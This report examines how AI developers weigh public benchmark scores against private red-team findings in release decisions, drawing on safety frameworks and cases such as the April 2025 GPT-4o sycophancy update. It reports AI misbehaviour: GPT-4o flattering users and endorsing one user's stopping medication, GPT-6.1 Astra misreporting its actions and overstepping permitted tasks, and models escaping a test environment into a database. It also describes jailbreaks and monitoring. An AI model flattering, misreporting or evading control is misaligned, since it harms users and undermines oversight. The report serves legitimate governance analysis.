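# How public benchmark results and private red-team findings shape AI release decisions

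## What evidence does a company have when it decides whether to release an AI model?

An AI developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. By then the developer has usually tested the model for weeks or months and has two kinds of evidence, public benchmark results and private findings. Public benchmarks are tests with a known design. Developers publish the scores, and outsiders use them to compare models. Private findings are results or warnings that only the developer, a contracted tester or a government body has seen at the time of the decision. Many come from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or fail to find its weaknesses. The two kinds of evidence can support opposite decisions, in which case someone has to decide which counts for more.

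### Forms of release

With general availability, the familiar form of release, anyone with an account can use the model through an app or a programming interface. The model itself stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can reverse a release. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI restored the previous version in about 24 hours, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

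A developer cannot fully withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, copy it and alter it. The developer can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies. It also can't rely on its safeguards staying in place in those copies. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* about their own pair of fully open models, from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Further training can remove a model's habit of refusing harmful requests, so the team had to consider what its models could do for a malicious user without those refusals.

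In a limited release, a company gives only selected organisations access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered Claude Mythos Preview to partners that maintain important software infrastructure and restricted them to cybersecurity work, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model. To offer a model of the same class more widely, Anthropic later created Claude Fable 5 as a separate option with additional safeguards, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

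A developer can also hold a model back. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model inaccurately described its actions in some of these tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

Staff usually get a model before anyone else does, and whether to allow this internal use has become a separate risk decision. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how the risk became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI models running without their usual guardrails, one of them still unreleased, broke out of a test environment and into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a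 model moved from research to internal deployment and another before it moved to external deployment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### The evidence in the order it arrives

In May 2025, OpenAI described its routine review of new models. The review begins with offline evaluations, in which the company runs the candidate model on fixed sets of questions, without live users, and scores it on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats these scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

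Experienced OpenAI staff also spend a lot of time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They look for things that automated tests miss, such as whether the model comes across as helpful and respectful. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks rest partly on judgement and taste.

Safety evaluations come next, and some of these can block a launch. In 2025 the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. A bad score could therefore be on record without formally affecting the decision. In the same post, the company promised to treat hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch from then on.

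OpenAI runs two further checks on models that may be among the most capable in the world. It tests whether the model could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it has its own staff and outsiders red-team the model. The red-teamers test how well the model resists known harms and look for risks that nobody has listed yet.

If the model still looks like an improvement after the earlier steps, OpenAI runs a small A/B test. A few users get the new version, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the old one. Laboratory tests cannot supply this evidence. The A/B test is also, in effect, a very small release, because its users are exposed to any problems the earlier steps missed.

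Since 2025, some companies have begun collecting evidence earlier in a model's development. OpenAI now wants evidence of good behaviour throughout training and has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of Mythos Preview before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. It had not held such a review for any earlier model.

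The Apertus project has no shareholders and a much smaller model, and its process ends in an unusually clear decision point. The team first ran standard safety benchmarks, then evaluated every release candidate by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The manual evaluation could block a release. For scenarios with malicious users, the testers also used "abliterated" copies, from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. Three outside bodies got early access: Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland for offensive hacking, the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus for overall risk, and Spiez Lab, a federal laboratory, for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The full manual report and a recommendation from the safety and security lead informed what Xu and colleagues call a "release/no-release decision".

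One reason not to rely on benchmarks alone is that a single security harm, if likely and severe, can be enough to stop a release, however well the model does elsewhere. A benchmark can stand in for general performance because performance is roughly an average, so a few wrong answers do little damage.

Manual testing found that the models did not reliably warn users against harmful health advice in Serbian, the low-resource language among the five. The team released them anyway because they did better than other commonly used open-weight models. That standard is defensible when people can already download the alternatives, but it also lets a team release a less safe model when other developers have been careless.

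Hand testing also found ordinary defects that the benchmarks had missed. Users of the previous version had complained that it degenerated in long conversations, which no test in the suite measured at the time. A month before the new release, 15 outside organisations tried the models for deployment. One of them, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that let the larger model invent the result of a tool it had called.

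### Public or private, number or judgement, ability or risk

Benchmark results are often public, numerical and about ability, while red-team results are often private, verbal and about danger. For example, Amazon's (2025) model card for its Nova family lists scores on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science) beside those of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. But these three properties can vary independently, and treating them as one leads to mistakes about which evidence has more influence on a release decision.

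A benchmark's scores can be public even when its questions are secret. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, separates a benchmark's content (the questions, the answers and the scoring) from its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). Stanford publishes both for its HELM benchmark. Scale AI publishes a leaderboard for SEAL but keeps the questions secret and discloses only broad task categories. The US standards institute NIST publishes its protocols for testing face recognition but uses images that no vendor has seen.

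A new model's benchmark scores are usually private until launch day. When the company decides whether to release the model, everybody knows what the test is, how rival models scored, and that people will soon compare the new model's scores with theirs.

Private evidence can also be numerical. Examples include A/B test results and, until a developer publishes them, the results of uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. Numerical tests can become too easy to be useful, however. Anthropic reported that this happened with Mythos Preview, which saturated many of the company's most objective tests. That left the company with trend lines, which it calls noisy, and reports from its own staff, which it calls inherently subjective.

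Public benchmarks can also measure risk. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, the smaller Apertus model complied with 1.3 per cent of direct requests but 31.5 per cent of jailbreaks, prompts written by people to get round refusals. Public evidence about risk can also take the form of judgement. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's risk assessments draw on outside research, literature reviews and experience with models already in use.

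All eight combinations occur in practice:

| | About ability | About risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public, numerical | MMLU and GPQA scores, as Amazon printed them | HarmBench scores for Apertus |
| Public, judgement | Users' votes between rival answers on Chatbot Arena, before the site turns them into a ranking | Published expert assessments of models already in use |
| Private, numerical | OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B results | Anthropic's virology uplift trial, before publication |
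| Private, judgement | OpenAI's "vibe checks" | Expert red-teaming at Anthropic; the Apertus safety lead's recommendation |

### Who sees what, and when

Safety staff see the most evidence, and they see it first. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings and collect internal comments, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final determination about risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group receives one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Executives probably receive much of the private evidence second-hand, condensed into a recommendation, whereas they see benchmark scores in the same form as everyone else will.

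Outside testers see what the developer chooses to show them. OpenAI reported for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it gave more than 100 external red-teamers successive snapshots of GPT-4o over several months before launching the model in 2024. In November 2026 it signed agreements for broader access with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, their staff may see training data, source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

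In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with staff whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

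Some of what these testers learn may stay private. Under terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

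Some governments also get access before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. Britain's AI Security Institute, a standing body for this work, has tested frontier models for three years and does not seek to impose requirements on developers, according to its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The only customers who see a model before launch are the partners in a limited release and the few users included in an A/B test.

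The public's main source of this evidence is the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer usually publishes on release day. The Mythos Preview card is more than 240 pages long and covers weapons-related risks, cybersecurity, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare, benchmark scores and staff impressions. A card makes many private findings public, but the developer writes it and publishes it after deciding to release the model. Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold material. The Apertus team doesn't publish its manual test criteria because they could help an attacker, but it offers its review report on request.

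### When a high score is a warning

A company overweights a public score when it lets the score influence a decision more than the score's accuracy justifies. Suppose that a model beats its predecessor on every published coding test, but a red-teamer reports that the model sometimes conceals what it has done. The coding scores are almost no evidence about concealment, so executives who worry less about it because the scores are good have overweighted them. Other executives might stay just as worried but release the model anyway because they think it is useful enough to justify the risk. They have made a value judgment, perhaps a bad one, but they have not misread the evidence. Outsiders cannot tell these two cases apart, so a release despite a warning does not by itself prove that the company overweighted the scores.

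High scores on capability tests can also be a reason not to release a model. Developers' written policies, called safety frameworks, specify which risks to test for and what must be in place before launch. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, then in development, might meet the "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and it paused internal work on the model until stricter security was in place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

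Public coding benchmarks measure some of the same underlying skill. The WMDP benchmark, which tests hazardous knowledge, shows a similar overlap in another field. The smaller Apertus model's score rose from 51.4 to 53.5 per cent between versions as its general ability improved, and Xu and colleagues report the figure without indicating whether a higher or lower score is better. A company that treats a record coding score only as a reason to launch may give it too much weight as a sign of merit and too little as a sign of danger.

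## What do companies' own safety rules say should decide a release?

Under most safety frameworks, a high score can be a warning. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a scheme in which developers set thresholds and matching safeguards in advance, and are prepared to pause if the safeguards are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

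Companies' safety rules mostly cover when a company must hold a model back. They leave open what makes a model worth releasing, the question to which public benchmark scores are most directly relevant.

### OpenAI's route from test to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be measurable, among other conditions. OpenAI puts some dangers that are harder to measure, such as a model deliberately doing badly on safety tests, in a separate research category with no thresholds.

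OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

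OpenAI first runs automated tests, as proxies for the dangerous ability, on every model its framework covers. It decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people may later find better ways to use the model.

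The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. In deciding, the group considers the preset scores but also uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", for instance about how sound a test is.

This order gives automated scores more influence than they might seem to have. If a model stays below the preset scores, the group may clear it without a deep dive. A danger that the automated tests miss could therefore fail to trigger the human testing most likely to find it. OpenAI reduces this problem by red-teaming its leading models as part of its routine review, but under the framework itself, expert testing depends on the group requesting it.

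When a model crosses a threshold, the group's report on safeguards covers how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A safety committee of the board can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. A red-teamer with a serious finding has to persuade a group that the CEO's team appointed, and then the CEO. The rules require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and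 the same people judge whether they do.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet Californian and European law. It sets a much lower threshold for the harms it covers: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI must also document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning invalid. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, OpenAI has no developed pre-release method and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

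According to the 2026 document, OpenAI has also, as a precaution, treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A test that has become too easy for a model then counts against release, because it can no longer show that the model is below the threshold.

### OpenAI's changes from August to November 2026

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the August warning about the model's cyber capability.

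In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model got that far. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, two weeks before the designation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the existing text, most of it from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a lack of monitoring that better release thresholds would not have fixed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires close monitoring when it trains its more capable models, which takes about 20 per cent extra computing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety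 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Who does the assessing is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes in an update that OpenAI says the team still exists.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the safety reviews OpenAI now requires before internal and external deployment. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI checks whether the model tries to get round security restrictions. It also replays records of real internal coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and automated attacks, and reviews the alerts the model set off during internal use. Outsiders also test its most capable models.

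These reviews make private evidence a more regular part of the process. How a model behaves when staff use it can become a reason to stop its public launch. But the Safety Advisory Group has a looser role than the staged design might suggest, because OpenAI writes only that the group "may" review the company's determinations.

A safety case requires the company to give evidence for each step of its argument that a model is safe, whereas a threshold rule can clear a model because testers found no signs of danger. Apollo Research's outside assessment, meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, gives an idea of these steps. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A coding benchmark supports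 none of these claims, and even a good score on a safety benchmark would support only part of the second.

### Anthropic's move from thresholds to overall risk

Anthropic used to make a more definite ruling on each model. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one, and then a formal "capability decision". The company asked whether particular tests could rule a dangerous ability in or out, and each finding determined which "AI Safety Level" of protection the model needed.

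Version 3, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, kept capability thresholds but made them less central. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together and combine what the models can do, how they tend to behave, how harm might come about and what protections are in place. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes its assessment of the risks. If it thinks its protections are strong enough, it may put less effort into deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

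The latest text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic keeps the standard this general because it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will reveal a dangerous ability or which protections will be enough. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

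Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows how such an argument works. Its assessment of misaligned models rests on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". Four claims support this one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and alignment tests. Two of the four support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify more confidence than any one of them alone, but only to the extent that they don't share blind spots, and deciding how far they do takes judgement.

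A threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows this discretion most clearly. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons that could do far more harm than any past catastrophe. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description simply because they made people more productive. The company decided that this was not the danger it had meant, ruled that the model was below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. By July, the test in the policy was instead whether a model could replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need.

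That was probably a sensible correction, because a company learns little from a threshold that almost any useful model crosses. But Anthropic also interpreted its own limit in favour of its model and then changed the limit. An outsider relying on the original wording could not have predicted how Anthropic would interpret it.

A second threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, looks more numerical. One way to cross it is a doubling in the rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend, but the measurements did not show why, so Anthropic's staff had to judge the cause. The company attributed the gain to causes other than automation and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

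People other than the Responsible Scaling Officer have gained more influence over Anthropic's process. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the company's shareholders, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. A reviewer's objection doesn't automatically stop a release.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but said that this decision did not follow from the policy's requirements. The four areas of risk it assessed under the policy did not include cyberattacks.

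### What happens if a rival goes first?

Both companies' rules let a competitor's behaviour affect release decisions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

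The argument for this clause is that a safeguard achieves less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The condition that the company stay safer than its rival is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does so only partly. If several companies had the same clause, each could stay slightly safer than the least careful developer while all of them lowered their standards.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, based on public evidence about their safeguards. The framework does not apply the clause's special conditions to this step. Public evidence that another company's safeguards are weak could therefore affect how much weight the group gives a private warning about OpenAI's own model.

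Anthropic's exception is broader in one respect. Under version 3, it would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and those that paused would lose their chance to do useful safety research. But it also promises to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

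To judge whether a rival's model is "comparable", a company would probably rely partly on public benchmarks, because it can rarely run its full private tests on a competitor's system. Published scores can therefore indirectly affect the safety decision. They may show that the two models have similar abilities, but reveal much less about whether the rival's safeguards work.

### Where public benchmarks enter the rules

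OpenAI's framework gives public benchmarks almost no formal role. It mentions them once, in a list of possible ways to check safeguards that includes public and private jailbreak benchmarks, expert red-teaming, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. The framework never lets a high score for general ability offset a dangerous finding.

Anthropic uses public tests to help assess risk. For Mythos Preview, it tracked the pace of progress with its own version of ECI, a capability index that also has a public leaderboard, and reported results on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and CyberGym. It considered these scores alongside red-teaming and trials with human participants, and none of them determined the release decision.

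Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google DeepMind also combines automated safety tests with manual red-teaming by specialist teams. The company published its first safety framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, partly to address models that might deceive people and escape their control, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Its documentation for the Gemini models reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities, which is useful because a model can refuse most harmful requests and still have dangerous abilities that a jailbreak would expose.

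METR found that the policies of Elon Musk's xAI and Magic, which develops coding models, put heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies' policies. A numerical limit is easier for outsiders to check than a company's opinion of its own argument. But it protects people only from dangers that the benchmark measures, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in use.

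The written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic give private tests and expert judgement more weight than public scores, but this does not establish which evidence has more influence in practice. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to address whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and OpenAI's leadership can accept risks that remain after safeguards. Strong benchmark results could affect either judgement by making a model look more valuable, though no rule gives them that role.

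### Judgement or fixed rules?

The main argument for discretion is that companies write thresholds before they know what the next model will be like. Read literally, Anthropic's weapons threshold would have covered many ordinary models, while its policy had no threshold for the hacking ability that led the company to restrict Mythos Preview. A rigid rule could have flagged ordinary models unnecessarily and missed the risk from Mythos Preview.

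GovAI, an AI governance research centre, also argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company does better, on balance, to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. The centre values the new reports for their information about risk, but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

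Critics think Anthropic gave up more than a badly designed rule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people relied on the earlier commitments and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. He still welcomes the company's openness about the change. In a second post with the same title, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can revise it at any time and its central standard depends on trust.

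Another reason for fixed rules is that a company can set them before it has a finished model and a launch date to defend. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk-management work before the final training run, partly because the work is less burdensome then. If the company publishes its result, outsiders can also check whether it ignored a preset score, whereas it is much harder to prove that a "strong argument" was too weak.

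Companies have used their discretion to be both more and less cautious. OpenAI treated uncertainty about a threshold as a reason for stronger protection, and Anthropic restricted a model that its policy would have let it release. But discretion also lets OpenAI's leadership overrule its advisers, and it let Anthropic decide afterwards what its weapons threshold had meant. A company could keep the advantages of judgement by fixing minimum requirements and allowing only exceptions that add caution. It would still have to write those requirements before seeing the next model, and poor wording would sometimes delay a harmless one.

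## When have good scores outweighed private warnings?

Companies' rules leave their leaders a lot of discretion, so the best evidence of what those leaders trust comes from launches that went ahead after someone objected. Companies rarely describe such disagreements. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the company explained its decision within days and *The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

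### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to prompts, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI based the new signal on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

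Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

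The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clearly its members explained why. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because executives can test for sycophancy if they are warned about it, but can do little with a vague sense that the model feels off.

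OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour said models should not be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists public datasets for the same purpose. OpenAI could have delayed the launch to run one of these tests. A score on a public benchmark might then have strengthened the testers' private warning, which was based on an impression.

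OpenAI considered whether subjective impressions alone justified holding back a GPT‑4o update with good test results. It launched the update, citing the positive reaction of users who had tried the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and some posted more worrying exchanges, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, the company described the launch as "the wrong call".

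The A/B result deserved little weight against this particular warning. If a flattering model and a more useful one each had an 80 per cent chance of winning such a test, a win would not change the odds that the model was flattering rather than more useful. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on the kind of approval that the test measured, so the test was not an independent check. The company overweighted the result in the strict sense, because it treated users' approval as evidence against flattery even though flattery itself makes users approve of a model.

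It's harder to say how much weight the testers' concerns deserved. OpenAI has not published how often testers disliked an update that later proved harmless, and people remember this case because it went wrong. If testers complain about most updates, a complaint is weak evidence of a problem. Even so, delaying the update a few days to check for sycophancy would have been a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling it.

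OpenAI relied on its own offline evaluations and A/B data, and no leaderboard or published benchmark appears in either account of the decision. The case is therefore evidence that measured results can outweigh expert judgement inside a company, but not that public benchmarks outweigh private tests.

OpenAI's second decision, which has had less attention, was to restore GG, a version from late March, rather than an earlier one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had acknowledged publicly that the last couple of updates, including GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI described GG as more balanced than HH, but did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. This is closer to a case of ability scores outweighing a known fault in behaviour, although the fault was public by then. It may also have been a value judgement,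 with the company accepting some flattery to keep a more capable model.

GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, and some of these conversations began before its release, so the April launch cannot account for them all. But the cases suggest that the danger went well beyond annoying flattery.

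### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised that hallucination, deception, and problems with a model's personality could block a launch. It said it would act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, let some users volunteer for an early "alpha" test, and publish known limitations with each update. The commitment to act on qualitative signals went beyond the Preparedness Framework, which focused on severe and measurable risks.

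Outsiders could not check much of this. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI also had not disclosed who approved the April update or what score a model needed for release. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded company records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records may eventually provide some of the missing information.

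GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than its predecessor at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI had clearly worked on the fault, but this doesn't prove that the company would hold back a popular model.

The company also kept its commercial metrics. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The goal didn't contradict the promise, but a future tester with a vague objection would still be arguing against a number the whole company was trying to raise.

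In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over how the model behaved. This is the best sign that the company kept its 2025 promise not to let an improvement on one measure cancel a failure on another. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model was less prone to laziness than earlier ones, but its overreach and inaccurate reporting still stopped the release. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the decisive evidence was a score or a tester's judgement. It was also under intense public scrutiny, so the 2025 promise may not have been the main reason for withholding the model.

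### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a few weeks before the GPT-4o update, and the dispute over them centred on a public ranking. LMArena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead implies winning about 64 per cent of direct comparisons. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat" version of one model, Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, classes this as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results in Meta's technical documentation.

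The experimental version of Meta's Maverick reached second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explains that people could not download this version. Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have been clearer about the customisation and promised to change its own policies. The downloadable version then ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of them older models. A user's post that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

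Meta denied cheating and said that it routinely experimented with different versions. The company had labelled the entry "experimental", and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. These points are a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking a rule, but a weaker answer to the complaint that leaderboard readers would assume the score applied to the model they could download.

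Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. By LeCun's account, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's generative AI organisation. LeCun openly disagreed with Meta's direction and had had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama, so he is well placed to describe the mood at the company but not the testing. If he is right about Zuckerberg's reaction, the scores may have misled Meta's own leadership as well as the public.

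No private risk warning about Llama 4 has been made public, so the launch doesn't show whether Meta would have let a good ranking outweigh one. It does show that a leading developer cared enough about a public ranking to submit a version of its model tuned for it. This practice could also affect safety decisions, because a company that uses one variant for its public scores and another for its safety tests can't properly weigh the results against each other.

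### Warnings before Bing and Bard

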